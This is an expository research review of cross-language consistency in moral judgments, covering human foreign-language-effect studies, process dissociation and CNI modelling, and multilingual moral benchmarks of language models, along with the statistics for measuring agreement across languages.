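These results count against two simple explanations. If people were guessing more in the foreign language, their answers to both dilemmas should have moved towards 50%, but answers to the switch dilemma hardly changed. The cause also wasn't something particular to Spanish or English, because English speakers were more willing to push in Spanish and Spanish speakers were more willing to push in English.

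Responses to the switch dilemma were nearly identical across languages, so a researcher who had used only that dilemma would have concluded that language makes no difference. Costa and colleagues think language matters less there because the dilemma is less emotional, but they accept that support for diverting the trolley may already have been too high for a foreign language to raise it.

The match is also weaker than it seems, because each student answered in only one language. Up to 39% of the students could have answered differently in the other language and the rates would still be 81% and 80%, as long as changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out. The study therefore can't measure how often one person gives the same verdict on the same case in both languages, which is what cross-language agreement measures for a model.

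Researchers have explained the footbridge result in several ways, and the rise from 18% to 44% fits all of them. Costa and colleagues argue that a foreign language provokes less emotion, which weakens the aversion to pushing. Cipolletti, McFarlane and Weissglass (2015), in *The Moral Foreign-Language Effect*, attribute it to more systematic reasoning. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, like Costa and colleagues, found the effect on the footbridge but not on the switch. Their participants reported weaker emotions in both dilemmas, but this did not account for the change in verdicts. They suggest that a foreign language makes social and moral norms harder to bring to mind. Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete (2026), in *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions*, test whether people feel less sure of their first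 answer in a foreign language and so reconsider it more.

Later work suggests the effect is smaller than it first appeared. In *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, Gawronski and Ng (2024) describe a meta-analysis that found a very small effect, and only in personal dilemmas such as the footbridge. The effect also varies with fluency. In the second experiment by Costa and colleagues, the foreign language raised willingness to push by 32 points among the less proficient students and by 20 among the more proficient. A 2017 study by Čavar and Tytus, cited in the doctoral thesis of Sayuri Hayakawa, one of Costa's co-authors, found no effect in highly proficient speakers.

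### Separating outcomes from norms

Someone who agrees to push the man may care more than other people do about saving the five, or less about the norm against killing. Their answer to the footbridge dilemma doesn't show which is true, because the two considerations conflict. In 2013 Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski addressed this by adapting a technique called process dissociation, which adds dilemmas where the considerations agree. For example, killing one person might save five others from a mild injury, so both the outcome and the norm count against it.

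The method assumes that answers come about in a fixed order. With probability U, the outcomes settle the answer. If they don't, the norm against harm settles it with probability D. If neither does, the person accepts the harm. So the rate at which people reject harm is:

when outcomes and the norm agree: U + (1 − U)D

when they conflict: (1 − U)D

Subtracting the second rate from the first gives U, and dividing the second by 1 − U gives D. Suppose that two groups answer the same dilemmas in different languages:

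| | Reject harm, no conflict | Reject harm, conflict | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Second group | 60% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.50 |

For the first group, U is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 and D is 0.40/0.60 = 0.67. For the second, U is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 and D is 0.40/0.80 = 0.50. The groups look identical on standard dilemmas, but the second is less sensitive to both considerations. In conflict cases, its lower U increases how often it rejects harm by exactly as much as its lower D reduces it.

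Hayakawa, Tannenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Thinking more or feeling less?*, found almost this pattern in bilingual people. Their six experiments included 1,277 native speakers of German, English or Spanish who had later learned another of these languages. Each participant judged twenty dilemmas, ten of each kind, in one language. Participants also had to pass a short reading test and translate one of the dilemmas, as a check on comprehension.

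According to Hayakawa's thesis, which reports the same experiments, D was 0.24 standard deviations lower in the foreign language and U was 0.25 lower. On the conflict dilemmas alone, the difference was only 0.01, so those dilemmas did not reproduce the original foreign-language effect. Hayakawa notes, however, that they were not the dilemmas used in earlier studies and that participants saw both kinds side by side. An Italian study, *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological*, also found a lower D in a foreign language and no significant change on the conflict dilemmas, but it found no drop in U.

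Hayakawa attributes the foreign-language effect to weaker feeling, not extra thought. The lower U is good evidence against extra thought as the cause, because U should have risen if a foreign language made people weigh consequences more carefully. In two of the three experiments where U clearly fell, it fell further among less proficient speakers, perhaps because the language itself took up much of their attention.

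The case for weaker feeling is less convincing. A lower D could reflect weaker emotion or, equally, norms that are harder to recall, as Geipel and colleagues propose. The case also depends on the assumption that outcomes come first. If instead the norm settles the answer first, with probability D, and outcomes matter only when it doesn't, then D is the rate at which people reject harm in conflict cases. In the invented example, both groups would have a D of 0.40 and would differ only in U, at 0.67 and 0.33. Hayakawa's participants rejected harm in conflict cases equally often in both languages, so on this version a foreign language weakened attention to outcomes but did not change the norm's influence. Both versions fit these data perfectly because each has two unknowns and two observed rates.

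Careless answers are another possible cause. If the first group in the table answered a fifth of its dilemmas by tossing a coin, it would reject harm in 74% of the dilemmas without conflict and 42% of those with it. U would fall from 0.40 to 0.32 and D from 0.67 to 0.62 without any change in moral views. Hayakawa's comprehension checks make this less likely but don't exclude it. In *Are people really less moral in their foreign language?*, Kirova, Tang and Conway (2023) used process dissociation with Russian speakers of English and concluded that proficiency and comprehension matter for the effect.

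### The CNI model

All of these dilemmas involve choosing whether to do something harmful, so a person who dislikes taking any kind of action will look like someone who respects the norm against harm. Gawronski and Ng illustrate the problem with a man who is about to fall from the footbridge into the trolley's path. His death would save the five, but a bystander could grab his arm. A person who follows the norm would refuse to push in the original story and would grab the arm in this one, while a person who just prefers to do nothing would do neither.

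The CNI model adds cases like the second one. Its parameters are sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). As in process dissociation, consequences settle the answer with probability C, and norms settle it with probability N if consequences don't. If neither does, the person chooses inaction with probability I. This predicts how often people will act in four types of dilemma:

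| Norm | Benefits of acting exceed costs | Costs of acting exceed benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids the act | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |
| Requires the act | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |

Unlike process dissociation, the model estimates three unknowns from four observed rates, so it can fail to fit the data. For instance, the gap between the two columns has to equal C in each row. Gawronski and Ng report an adequate fit in all but a few studies. When researchers tested the same Americans a month apart, the scores correlated at 0.81 for C and 0.84 for N, but only 0.41 for I.

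A change in I could easily be mistaken for the fall in D that Hayakawa found. Suppose people in the first group above became readier to act in a foreign language, and so rejected harm in 70% of the cases without conflict and 30% of those with it. Process dissociation would leave U at 0.40 but lower D to 0.50, as if the norm had weakened.

*Resolving the Limitations of the CNI Model in Moral Decision Making* describes theoretical and methodological objections to the CNI model. It also describes a rival method, the CAN algorithm, which likewise estimates sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms, and a preference for action or inaction. The CNI model also places consequences before norms, so changing that order could change what its scores appear to show, as it did for process dissociation.

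### Whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in two languages

Survey researchers face a similar difficulty when they translate a questionnaire. They usually suppose that the answer to a question depends on an underlying attitude:

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

The loading is how much the average answer rises with each one-point increase in the attitude, and the intercept is the average answer when the attitude is zero. Suppose a question about loyalty has a loading of 0.5 in both English and Hindi, but an intercept of 1 in English and 1.5 in Hindi, perhaps because the milder Hindi wording is easier to agree with. An English speaker whose concern for loyalty is 5 will answer 3.5 on average, and so will a Hindi speaker whose concern is only 4.

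Measurement invariance is the requirement that such differences be absent. It comes in three increasingly strict forms:

- **Configural invariance:** the same questions belong together in each language, so that those meant to measure loyalty do measure one thing.
- **Metric invariance:** the loadings are also equal. Researchers can then compare relationships, such as whether loyalty goes with religiosity to the same degree in both languages.
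- **Scalar invariance:** the intercepts are equal as well. Only then can researchers compare averages.

The loyalty question above satisfies metric but not scalar invariance. The equivalent in moral verdicts is a threshold shift, in which someone judges more or less harshly but gives their considerations the same relative weight. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) similarly distinguish a change in a language model's baseline harshness from a change in its priorities.

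The best-known test of this kind in moral psychology concerns moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few basic types. The original questionnaire covered care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. A 2020 study by Iurino and Saucier found that a short version of it was not invariant across 27 countries, and another study found that Iranians' and Americans' scores could not be directly compared.

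Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, wrote a new version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and gave it to people in 25 populations in their local languages. They split fairness into equality (equal treatment and equal shares) and proportionality (rewards that match effort or merit). They tested whether the questionnaire measured the six foundations comparably across 19 of the populations (3,902 people) and concluded that it performed well across cultures.

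They used alignment, a method that looks for a solution in which most loadings and intercepts are close and a few may differ. This standard is easier to meet than exact equality, and the choice of standard can affect the result. In *Measurement invariance of the moral vitalism scale across 28 cultural groups*, a study of the belief that good and evil are real forces, exact tests gave only marginal support for partial metric invariance. An approximate method supported partial scalar invariance, a stronger claim.

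Atari and colleagues also found that the relations between the foundations varied across cultures, as did which foundations were central to the network. So two populations can share a set of moral concerns and still connect them differently. A model might likewise recognise loyalty in both English and Hindi but link it to authority in only one of them.

We can learn little from invariance across languages about what happens inside a bilingual person. Invariance requires Hindi speakers' answers to vary among themselves in the same way as English speakers' answers do, which could be true even if no one in the study spoke both languages.

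### Following a principle without being able to state it

The most direct way to find out why someone reached a verdict is to ask. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) tested how well this works on about 5,000 website visitors. They focused on the principle of double effect, which holds that causing harm as a side effect of a greater good can be permissible even when causing the same harm as a means to that good would be wrong.

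In the researchers' versions of the switch and footbridge cases, 89% of people thought it permissible to turn the train and 11% thought it permissible to shove the man. That pair can't isolate the principle, so the researchers also wrote a closely matched one. In both new stories, a bystander can throw a switch that sends the train onto a side track, where a heavy object will slow it down and give five men time to escape. In Ned's story the heavy object is a man, and in Oscar's it is an inanimate object with a man standing in front of it. The same number of people die in each case and neither bystander touches anyone, but only Ned needs the man to be there. Among people who saw only one story or saw it first, 56% thought Ned's act permissible and 72% thought Oscar's was.

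When people saw both stories in one session, only 5.8% judged them differently. Hauser and colleagues think the stories looked so alike that people repeated their first answer. So the researchers returned to some participants about 20 weeks later with the story those participants hadn't yet seen. Of the 207 who replied, 68 rejected Ned's act and accepted Oscar's, and the researchers asked those 68 why.

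Very few people could explain it, although the researchers accepted any true difference between the stories as a sufficient justification. They set aside 45 of the 68 answers because these were blank or added assumptions to the story. Only three of the other 23 were sufficient. People did better on the switch and the footbridge, but 70% of their usable justifications were still insufficient. Some said it was a gut feeling. Others appealed to the number of lives saved in one case and to the wrongness of killing in the other, without explaining why they had changed their reason. People who had read moral philosophy gave sufficient answers 41% of the time, compared with 27% for those who had not.

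Hauser and colleagues distinguish operative principles, which guide a person's judgments, from expressed principles, which the person gives as reasons. A related study, *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006), found that when giving reasons, people generally mentioned that an act was worse than an omission, or that it involved physical contact, but generally did not mention the difference between means and side effects. How well people can report a principle therefore depends on the principle.

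We can infer from the Ned and Oscar verdicts that people who could not have reported a sensitivity to means still had one, because the two stories differ in little else. But the study can't show whether that sensitivity carries across languages, because the participants, who came from 120 countries, all answered in English. That includes the 24 people from India who judged the switch or the footbridge.

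### What carries over to models

The arithmetic of process dissociation and the CNI model applies to any source of verdicts, so researchers can use it on a language model and avoid a weakness of the human studies. A bilingual person who has judged a dilemma in English will remember it when she sees it in Hindi, which is one reason to give each participant a single language. A model can judge every dilemma in both languages with no memory of its earlier answers, as long as each judgment takes place in a separate conversation. A model that sees Ned and Oscar together might repeat its first answer, as people did.

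The distinction between norms and inaction matters at least as much for models. If answering "no" always means rejecting harm, process dissociation would count a bias towards the word "no", like the one Huang measured, as respect for the norm. A model that understands Hindi less well than English could also have lower U and D in Hindi just because it misreads more of the stories and so makes more random errors.

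Measurement invariance is harder to apply to a model, because it concerns variation between respondents and a single model is only one respondent. Researchers could test many models, but the result would describe the collection and not any one model. They could also instruct one model to answer as many different people, but the result would then depend on how the model imitates people.

The psychological explanations apply least to models. A model has no native language in the ordinary sense, although English may play a similar role if most of its training text is English. The human studies don't show that a model has an emotional reaction to the footbridge dilemma that using Hindi could weaken. If a model were more willing to endorse pushing the man in one language than in another, its verdicts would resemble the foreign-language effect, but the cause might be quite different.

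Equal values of U and D in English and Hindi would not show that a model applies the same moral abstractions in both languages, because D measures sensitivity to a norm against harm but does not identify the norm. The invented model, which uses a means rule in English and a force rule in Hindi, would have the same D in both languages if every harm in the test were a push. To find the difference, a researcher would need matched pairs like Ned and Oscar in each language, along with pairs that vary force and keep the means fixed.

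## How often moral verdicts match across languages, and how much a match proves

A researcher who has a model's English and Hindi verdicts on the same cases can count the matches, but few studies report that count. Many report how close a model comes to human answers in each language, or how harsh its verdicts are on average. Both measures can be the same in two languages even when many individual verdicts differ.

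### Tests of GPT-4 and its contemporaries

Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, gave nine dilemmas to GPT-4, ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2 in English, Chinese, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Swahili, though Llama 2 could not handle the long Hindi prompts. Five of the dilemmas came from the Defining Issues Test, a psychological test in which people give a verdict and then rank the considerations behind it. In one, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. The models could choose either side or say they couldn't decide. The researchers asked about each dilemma 48 times per language, changing the order of the options and considerations.

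GPT-4's verdicts varied much less across languages than those of the other two models. All three models answered similarly in English and Spanish, while their Russian verdicts tended to differ from the rest, especially for GPT-4 and Llama 2. Khandelwal and colleagues presented the verdicts as colour maps, so these differences are hard to quantify.

On two of the nine dilemmas, all three models leaned the same way in every language. Their answers favoured hiring a minority candidate in a prejudiced community and having a rich country share its innovations with a poor neighbour. Because models from two companies agreed, these matches probably depend more on the dilemmas than on how any one model handles Hindi or Swahili.

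Khandelwal and colleagues also suggest that a model with little Hindi or Swahili training data may in effect translate the dilemma into English, judge it and translate the answer back. Llama 2 sometimes replied in English to questions in Swahili and even Chinese. If they are right, some matches come from a shared abstraction that depends on English.

Many of the same researchers tested the same three models and six languages in a companion study. Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language*, combined dilemmas with policies drawn from deontology, virtue ethics and consequentialism. GPT-4 was again the most consistent across languages, while ChatGPT and Llama 2 showed significant biases outside English. The biases varied by language in all three models.

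*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models in 107 languages. In its dataset, MultiTP, a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. The 460 dilemmas in each language vary the species, sex, fitness, social status, age and number of those at risk. For each language, the researchers calculated six percentages, such as how often a model spared humans over pets or more lives over fewer. They compared these percentages with data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million human answers to similar dilemmas.

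Most models' preferences clearly varied with the language. For example, Llama 3.1 70B always spared humans over pets in languages such as English and German, but gave more weight to animals in Georgian and Filipino.

MultiTP can show which of six features influence a model in each language, but it can't distinguish the means rule from the force rule. In all 460 dilemmas, the car never hits one group as a way of saving the other, and nobody pushes anyone, so neither rule counts against either choice.

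### Why accuracy and averages don't measure agreement

Jin and colleagues summarise each model by its distance from human preferences:

distance = √(sum of the squared differences on the six preferences)

A model can be equally far from human preferences in two languages and still judge differently in each. Suppose people spare the larger group 70% of the time, while a model does so 90% of the time in English and 50% of the time in Hindi. If it matches people on everything else, its distance from them is 0.2 in both languages, even though its own rates differ by 40 percentage points. Llama 3.1 70B had similar distances in Hindi (0.51) and Arabic (0.54), but this doesn't show that it answered alike in the two. Jin and colleagues also found that most models were no further from human preferences in less widely spoken languages. This is encouraging evidence about one kind of inequality between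 languages, but it doesn't show that the models' judgments match across them.

*Moral Reasoning Across Languages* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured five models' accuracy, the share of verdicts that match a human label, on 2,170 scenarios in English, Chinese, Russian, Vietnamese and Indonesian. On the single-sentence scenarios, GPT-4 matched the label 96.5% of the time in English and 86.7% in Vietnamese. Farid and colleagues likewise found that models generally do best in English, even when the human labels came from Chinese speakers.

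When there are only two possible answers, accuracy puts limits on agreement. If a model's accuracy is *a* in one language and *b* in another, and both are above one half, then:

a + b − 1 ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |a − b|

A model's verdicts in two languages agree least when its mistakes fall on different cases and most when the mistakes overlap as much as possible. GPT-4's accuracy in English and Vietnamese puts its agreement between 83.2% and 90.2%, a fairly narrow range. GPT-3.5 was right 75.3% of the time in Russian and 75.6% in Indonesian, so its agreement between those languages could be anywhere from 50.9% to 99.7%.

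Zhou and colleagues concluded that the models were inconsistent, partly because most of their statistical comparisons between languages were not significant. But a non-significant result means only that the test didn't detect a difference, which is neither evidence of inconsistency nor proof of agreement. The drop from English to Vietnamese is better evidence that language matters.

They also ran an experiment that bears more directly on whether the model uses the same moral abstractions across languages. They trained Llama 3 8B further on correctly labelled scenarios in one language and tested it in the others. Training in Indonesian raised its accuracy on the single-sentence scenarios from 88.3% to 91.5% in English and from 79.7% to 83.7% in Chinese. Training on wrong labels in Indonesian lowered English accuracy to 86.1%. Something the model learned in one language therefore affected its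 verdicts in another. It may have been a moral consideration, but it could also have been the format of the task or a general tendency to give one of the two answers.

Average harshness hides individual verdicts in a similar way. Li, Kang and De Bie (2025), in *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, collected 847 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They gave the posts to five models in English and in Chinese translation. Where the forum had blamed the writer, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 blamed the writer less often in Chinese than in English, with drops of over 20%. Claude 4.0 Sonnet's rate was stable.

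A large drop in the rate of blame must mean that many verdicts changed. Claude's rate was stable, but its individual verdicts could still have changed in ways that cancelled out. The same is true of the nearly equal switch results in Costa and colleagues' study of people. Li, Kang and De Bie also warn that DeepSeek both translated the posts and judged them. They cite Kumar and Jurgens's UniMoral benchmark (2025) among earlier studies that found significant variation in moral judgments between languages. In later work, Li and colleagues found that the language a model reasons in shifts its verdicts about twice as much as the language of the question.

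Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, compared attitudes instead of verdicts. She gave four models the questionnaire by Atari and colleagues 100 times in each of eight languages, using the official translations. Language and model both affected the scores on all six moral foundations, and the effect of language differed between models. For example, GPT-3.5's average score for care was 4.70 out of 5 in English, French, Spanish and Russian, but 4.07 in Arabic, Farsi, Chinese and Japanese.

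These are differences between averages, so they could be threshold shifts, in which a model agrees more readily with everything in some languages. GPT-3.5 did score higher in the first group of languages on five of the six foundations. GPT-4o mini doesn't fit this explanation, because it scored higher on care in the first group but higher on equality and authority in the second.

### Results from newer models

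Verdicts and attitudes still vary with language in more recent models. In a small, informal test in March 2026, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated topics from 0 to 100 for how important and positive they were for society. Homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion generally scored lower when the prompt was in Arabic, while religion scored higher. Ratings of democracy, free speech and gender equality were fairly stable. The test covered only four languages and asked about broad topics, not specific cases to which a model could apply a rule.

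*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026), a much larger study, gives the best current picture of how closely moral judgments match case by case. It draws on 1.1 million replies from eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, in six languages. The researchers used up to 105 short stories, most of them published vignettes that people had already rated for wrongness. They asked about each story with opposite words, such as "wrong" and "right", and averaged the results so that a preference for one word would cancel out. This gave each story a score between 0 and 1 for each model and language.

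One model's scores in two languages had an average correlation of 0.88 and differed by 0.10 per story. Scores from two different models in the same language had a correlation of 0.81 and differed by 0.15. So changing the language altered the judgments less than changing the model did.

But two separate networks share no internal variables, and their judgments still correlate at 0.81, because all models condemn the worst acts and accept the harmless ones. A high correlation between a model's English and Chinese scores, such as 0.88, therefore doesn't require any shared mechanism.

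Huang and colleagues dealt with this by subtracting the average score that all the models gave each story in a language, and then each model's own average. The remaining scores show how a model's judgments of particular stories differ from other models' judgments, apart from any general harshness or leniency. A model's remaining scores in one language had an average correlation of 0.56 with those in another. Eight models in six languages gave 48 sets of scores. For 39 of them, the most similar other set came from the same model in another language. Random matching would give about 5 such matches.

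Unusual judgments that recur in several languages are better evidence of a common source than judgments every model makes, because they are less likely to recur by coincidence. The correlations between languages varied by model, from 0.69 to 0.97 for GPT-6.1 sol but only from 0.14 to 0.50 for Qwen3.8-27B. When the models answered in a free sentence instead of choosing between lettered statements, only 15 of the 48 sets were closest to a set from the same model in another language. The common source could be something other than a moral rule, such as a model's response to particular topics. Huang and colleagues say their result is not evidence of a language-independent internal state.

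They also found that researchers can miscount matches when questions are phrased negatively. English speakers who do not agree may answer "Do you not agree?" with either "yes" or "no". In Japanese, *hai* ("yes") to a neutral question of this kind usually confirms that the speaker does not agree. When the question was negative, interpreting the opening "yes" or "no" by a fixed rule gave a judgment that contradicted the rest of the model's sentence in 31.3% of replies, compared with 3.3% for plain questions. A study that scored only the first word could report a disagreement between English and Japanese when the model had made the same judgment in both, or a match when its judgments differed.

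### Correcting for chance and for rewording

Even a correctly counted match may be a coincidence. Suppose a model's verdict is "wrong" in 80% of cases in English and 80% in Hindi, and "permissible" in the rest, and that the verdicts in the two languages are unrelated. Both verdicts will be "wrong" in 64% of cases and "permissible" in 4%, so they will match in 68%.

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

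κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa (κ) is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If the model's verdicts match in 84% of cases and chance alone would produce 68% agreement, κ = (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5, which is half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Correcting for chance matters more when the verdicts are more lopsided. A model that says "wrong" 95% of the time in both languages would reach 90.5% agreement by chance, so 95% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.47.

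A model can have a high kappa while applying different rules in two languages. Kappa corrects for the matches expected from how often the model says "wrong", but not for matches that occur because two rules condemn the same cases. The invented model from the first section, which follows the means rule in English and the force rule in Hindi, says "wrong" in half of the twenty dilemmas in each language. Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and its actual agreement of 80% gives a kappa of 0.6. On the sixteen push and switch cases alone, its kappa would be 1.

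Agreement across languages can also be compared with agreement across paraphrases in one language. If an English question and its English paraphrase get the same verdict only four times out of five, it is unremarkable for English and Hindi to match that often. Jin and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of their prompts and tested two Llama 3 models in 14 languages. Pairs of paraphrases got the same answer 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.56. In 75.9% of cases, at least four of the five paraphrases got the same answer.

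If a model's verdicts matched much less often across languages than across paraphrases, that would suggest that language has an effect beyond that of rewording. If they matched about equally often, that would suggest that language has no such effect, at least in the cases tested. Similar rates still wouldn't establish a shared abstraction, because a model with a different rule for each language could produce them if those rules implied the same verdict in every test case.

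The comparison has to use the same model and the same dilemmas. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that trivial edits to everyday dilemmas changed the verdict only 7.5% of the time, so the 81% figure from MultiTP can't be used as a standard for all models and dilemmas.

### What a match on a diagnostic case is worth

A match supports a shared abstraction only if it is more likely with one than without one, and the invented example is simple enough to show how much more likely it can be. Suppose a researcher is considering two hypotheses:

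- **One rule:** the model uses the means rule in both English and Hindi.
- **Two rules:** the model uses the means rule in English and the force rule in Hindi.

Suppose also that the model misapplies its rule 5% of the time, giving the opposite verdict, and that mistakes in one language are independent of mistakes in the other.

In a trapdoor case, the man's death is a means but involves no personal force. If the model has one rule, its two verdicts match when it makes no mistake or makes a mistake in both languages:

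0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

If it has two rules, they require different verdicts, so the verdicts match only when the model makes exactly one mistake:

0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095

A match is therefore about 9.5 times as likely with one rule as with two. The same is true of the collision cases, where there is force but the harm isn't a means. If the verdicts match on all four diagnostic cases, the combined factor is about 8,200. Someone who had thought two rules 100 times more likely than one should then think one rule about 82 times more likely than two. A mismatch favours two rules by the same factor as a match favours one, so three matches and one mismatch would favour one rule by about 91 to 1.

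On the other sixteen cases, the probability of a match is 0.905 under both hypotheses, so these matches favour neither, and a thousand more push and switch cases would not change that. Only cases like the remaining four, where the two hypotheses give different probabilities, can help tell them apart.

The strength of the evidence depends heavily on how often the model makes mistakes:

| Mistakes per verdict | Chance of a match with one rule | Chance of a match with two rules | One match favours one rule by | Four matches favour it by |
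|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.905 | 0.095 | 9.5 to 1 | 8,200 to 1 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.18 | 4.6 to 1 | 430 to 1 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.32 | 2.1 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.4 to 1 | 3.6 to 1 |

Paraphrases offer a way to estimate how often a model makes mistakes. If it applies one rule to two wordings of a case and its mistakes are independent, the wordings will get matching verdicts as often as two languages that share a rule. Jin and colleagues found that paraphrases got matching verdicts 81% of the time, which corresponds to a mistake rate of about 11%. At that rate, one match on a diagnostic case multiplies the odds that two languages share a rule by about 4.3, and four matches multiply them by about 330.

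The arithmetic makes the assumption that mistakes are independent look much safer than it is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has seen all four diagnostic stories in both languages and simply repeats the published verdicts, which match. The probability of four matches then rises from about 0.00008 to just over 0.1 if the model has two rules, and is about 0.70 if it has one. The evidence for one rule falls from 8,200 to 1 to about 7 to 1. Four trapdoor stories that differ only in the characters' names create a similar problem, because whatever makes the model misjudge one will probably make it misjudge the others.

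The calculation also compares only the two hypotheses the researcher thought of. A rule that condemns deliberately moving someone into the trolley's path would forbid the push and the trapdoor and permit the switch and the accidental collision, just as the means rule does. A model that used the means rule in English and this new rule in Hindi would match on all twenty dilemmas, and the four matches that seemed decisive would not count against this possibility. To separate the two rules, the researcher would need a case like Ned's from Hauser and colleagues' study, in which the man whose body stops the train is already on the track.

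Matches alone also don't show which rule the model uses in both languages. A model that used the force rule in both would match on the diagnostic cases as often as one that used the means rule in both. The researcher can tell them apart by looking at the verdicts, since a model using the force rule would permit the trapdoor killing and one using the means rule would condemn it.

### Easy cases, safety training and refusals

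When a match is uninformative, the most common reason is probably that the case is easy. Huang and colleagues sorted their stories into acceptable, contested and clearly wrong before running any model. On the contested stories, one model's scores in two languages had a correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.62 for two different models in one language. On the clear violations, the figures were 0.43 and 0.46. Almost every model condemned those acts in every language, so the small remaining differences between stories didn't distinguish one model from another. A test made up of clear violations would produce very high agreement but almost no evidence of what caused it.

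Researchers sometimes make their tests easier on purpose. Zhou and colleagues removed scenarios with conflicting or ambiguous moral content, and Li, Kang and De Bie removed contested Reddit posts. This makes sense for measuring accuracy, which requires clear right answers, but it probably removes many of the cases where different moral rules would lead to different verdicts.

Safety training could also produce matches. After a model has learned to continue text, developers train it further to give answers they consider acceptable. This training might teach the model to give the same disapproving verdict when a word like "bribe" appears in any language, whatever it learned about bribery from Hindi or Danish text.

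Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, proposes this explanation for some of his own results. He tested whether models judge acts such as bribery and tax evasion more leniently in the languages of countries with less reliable institutions. In his first study, six models gave 48,128 ratings in nine languages. Some cases openly mentioned the institutional problem, such as an informal payment to an official for a permit, while others were personal dilemmas unrelated to institutions. Ratings of the institutional cases varied no more between languages than ratings of the personal ones.

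In a second study, Powdthavee added versions that left the institutional problem implicit. Ratings of these versions varied more between languages than ratings of personal dilemmas did (p = .007), but ratings of the explicit versions again did not (p = .142). He suggests that explicit wording triggers a uniform response from safety training, and that this response hides differences the models learned from each language.

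The evidence for this is suggestive but weak. His main planned test compared the implicit and explicit versions directly, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = .086). He also inferred the role of safety training from the pattern of ratings. If he is right, a match on an openly described bribe may depend mainly on the word for bribe, and researchers would learn more by describing the same payment without calling it a bribe.

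The differences were small even in the implicit versions. On a five-point scale, the standard deviation across languages ranged from 0.04, for one of the nepotism cases, to 0.34. These figures combine the ratings of several models, so opposite shifts in different models could have partly cancelled out.

Refusals are harder to classify. Suppose a model refuses to judge the same 40 of 100 dilemmas in both languages and gives matching verdicts on 45 of the other 60. Its agreement is 85% if the researcher counts refusals as verdicts and 75% if the researcher leaves them out. The 85% figure mixes moral judgment with a tendency to refuse, while the 75% figure covers only the dilemmas the model judged, which may be the easier ones.

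Refusals can also depend on topic and language. Jin and colleagues found that models gave definite answers about species and numbers of lives but avoided choosing by gender. GPT-3 refused 12.1% of the time, and newer models refused much more often. In the informal test from March 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all 20 times in Hindi, but not in the other languages.

Some researchers try to prevent refusals. Jin and colleagues had the model complete a sentence saying which group the car should save, and Aksoy forbade words such as "cannot" and "unfortunately". These methods produce more verdicts, but a verdict the model gives only because of them may not be the one it would give a user.

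### What translation keeps and what it loses

Nearly all of these studies translated their cases from English, often by machine. A bad translation can create a mismatch because the model is in effect judging a different act. A close translation can also help create a match because it keeps the original writer's choice of details and, often, the tone.

Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, tested how much moral content machine translation preserves. He started with about 50,000 English Reddit and Twitter posts that people had already labelled by moral foundation, and had Claude Sonnet translate them into Polish. He trained one classifier to predict the labels from the English text and another from the Polish.

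Skórski scored the classifiers by the probability that they would rank a random post with a given label above a random post without it. For care, the score on the Reddit posts was 0.850 in English and 0.843 in Polish. The largest drop in either full collection was for authority on Twitter, from 0.837 to 0.818. Skórski thinks this reflects differences in how Polish speakers express authority rather than mistranslation, but he notes that checking this would require Polish speakers to label the posts themselves.

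In a sample of about 200 posts from each of ten sources, a Claude model found no problems with 94.6% of the translations and serious errors in 1.5%. Since Claude had also done the translating, it may have overlooked errors it tends to make. In one of Skórski's examples, the writer of a post asked if he was wrong to have slept with a woman to break up a couple, and the Polish version used a much coarser verb. The translation kept the moral topic, but a model that reacts to tone might judge the writer more harshly in Polish.

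These results are reassuring for research that sorts texts into broad categories, but less so for the invented dilemmas, where one connecting word can matter. "He pushes the man so that his body stops the trolley" presents the death as a means, while "he pushes the man, and his body stops the trolley" leaves this unclear. A classifier for care could label both sentences the same way because both are about harm, but the means rule might apply differently to each. Researchers would need bilingual readers to check whether the translation preserves the feature that the test depends on.

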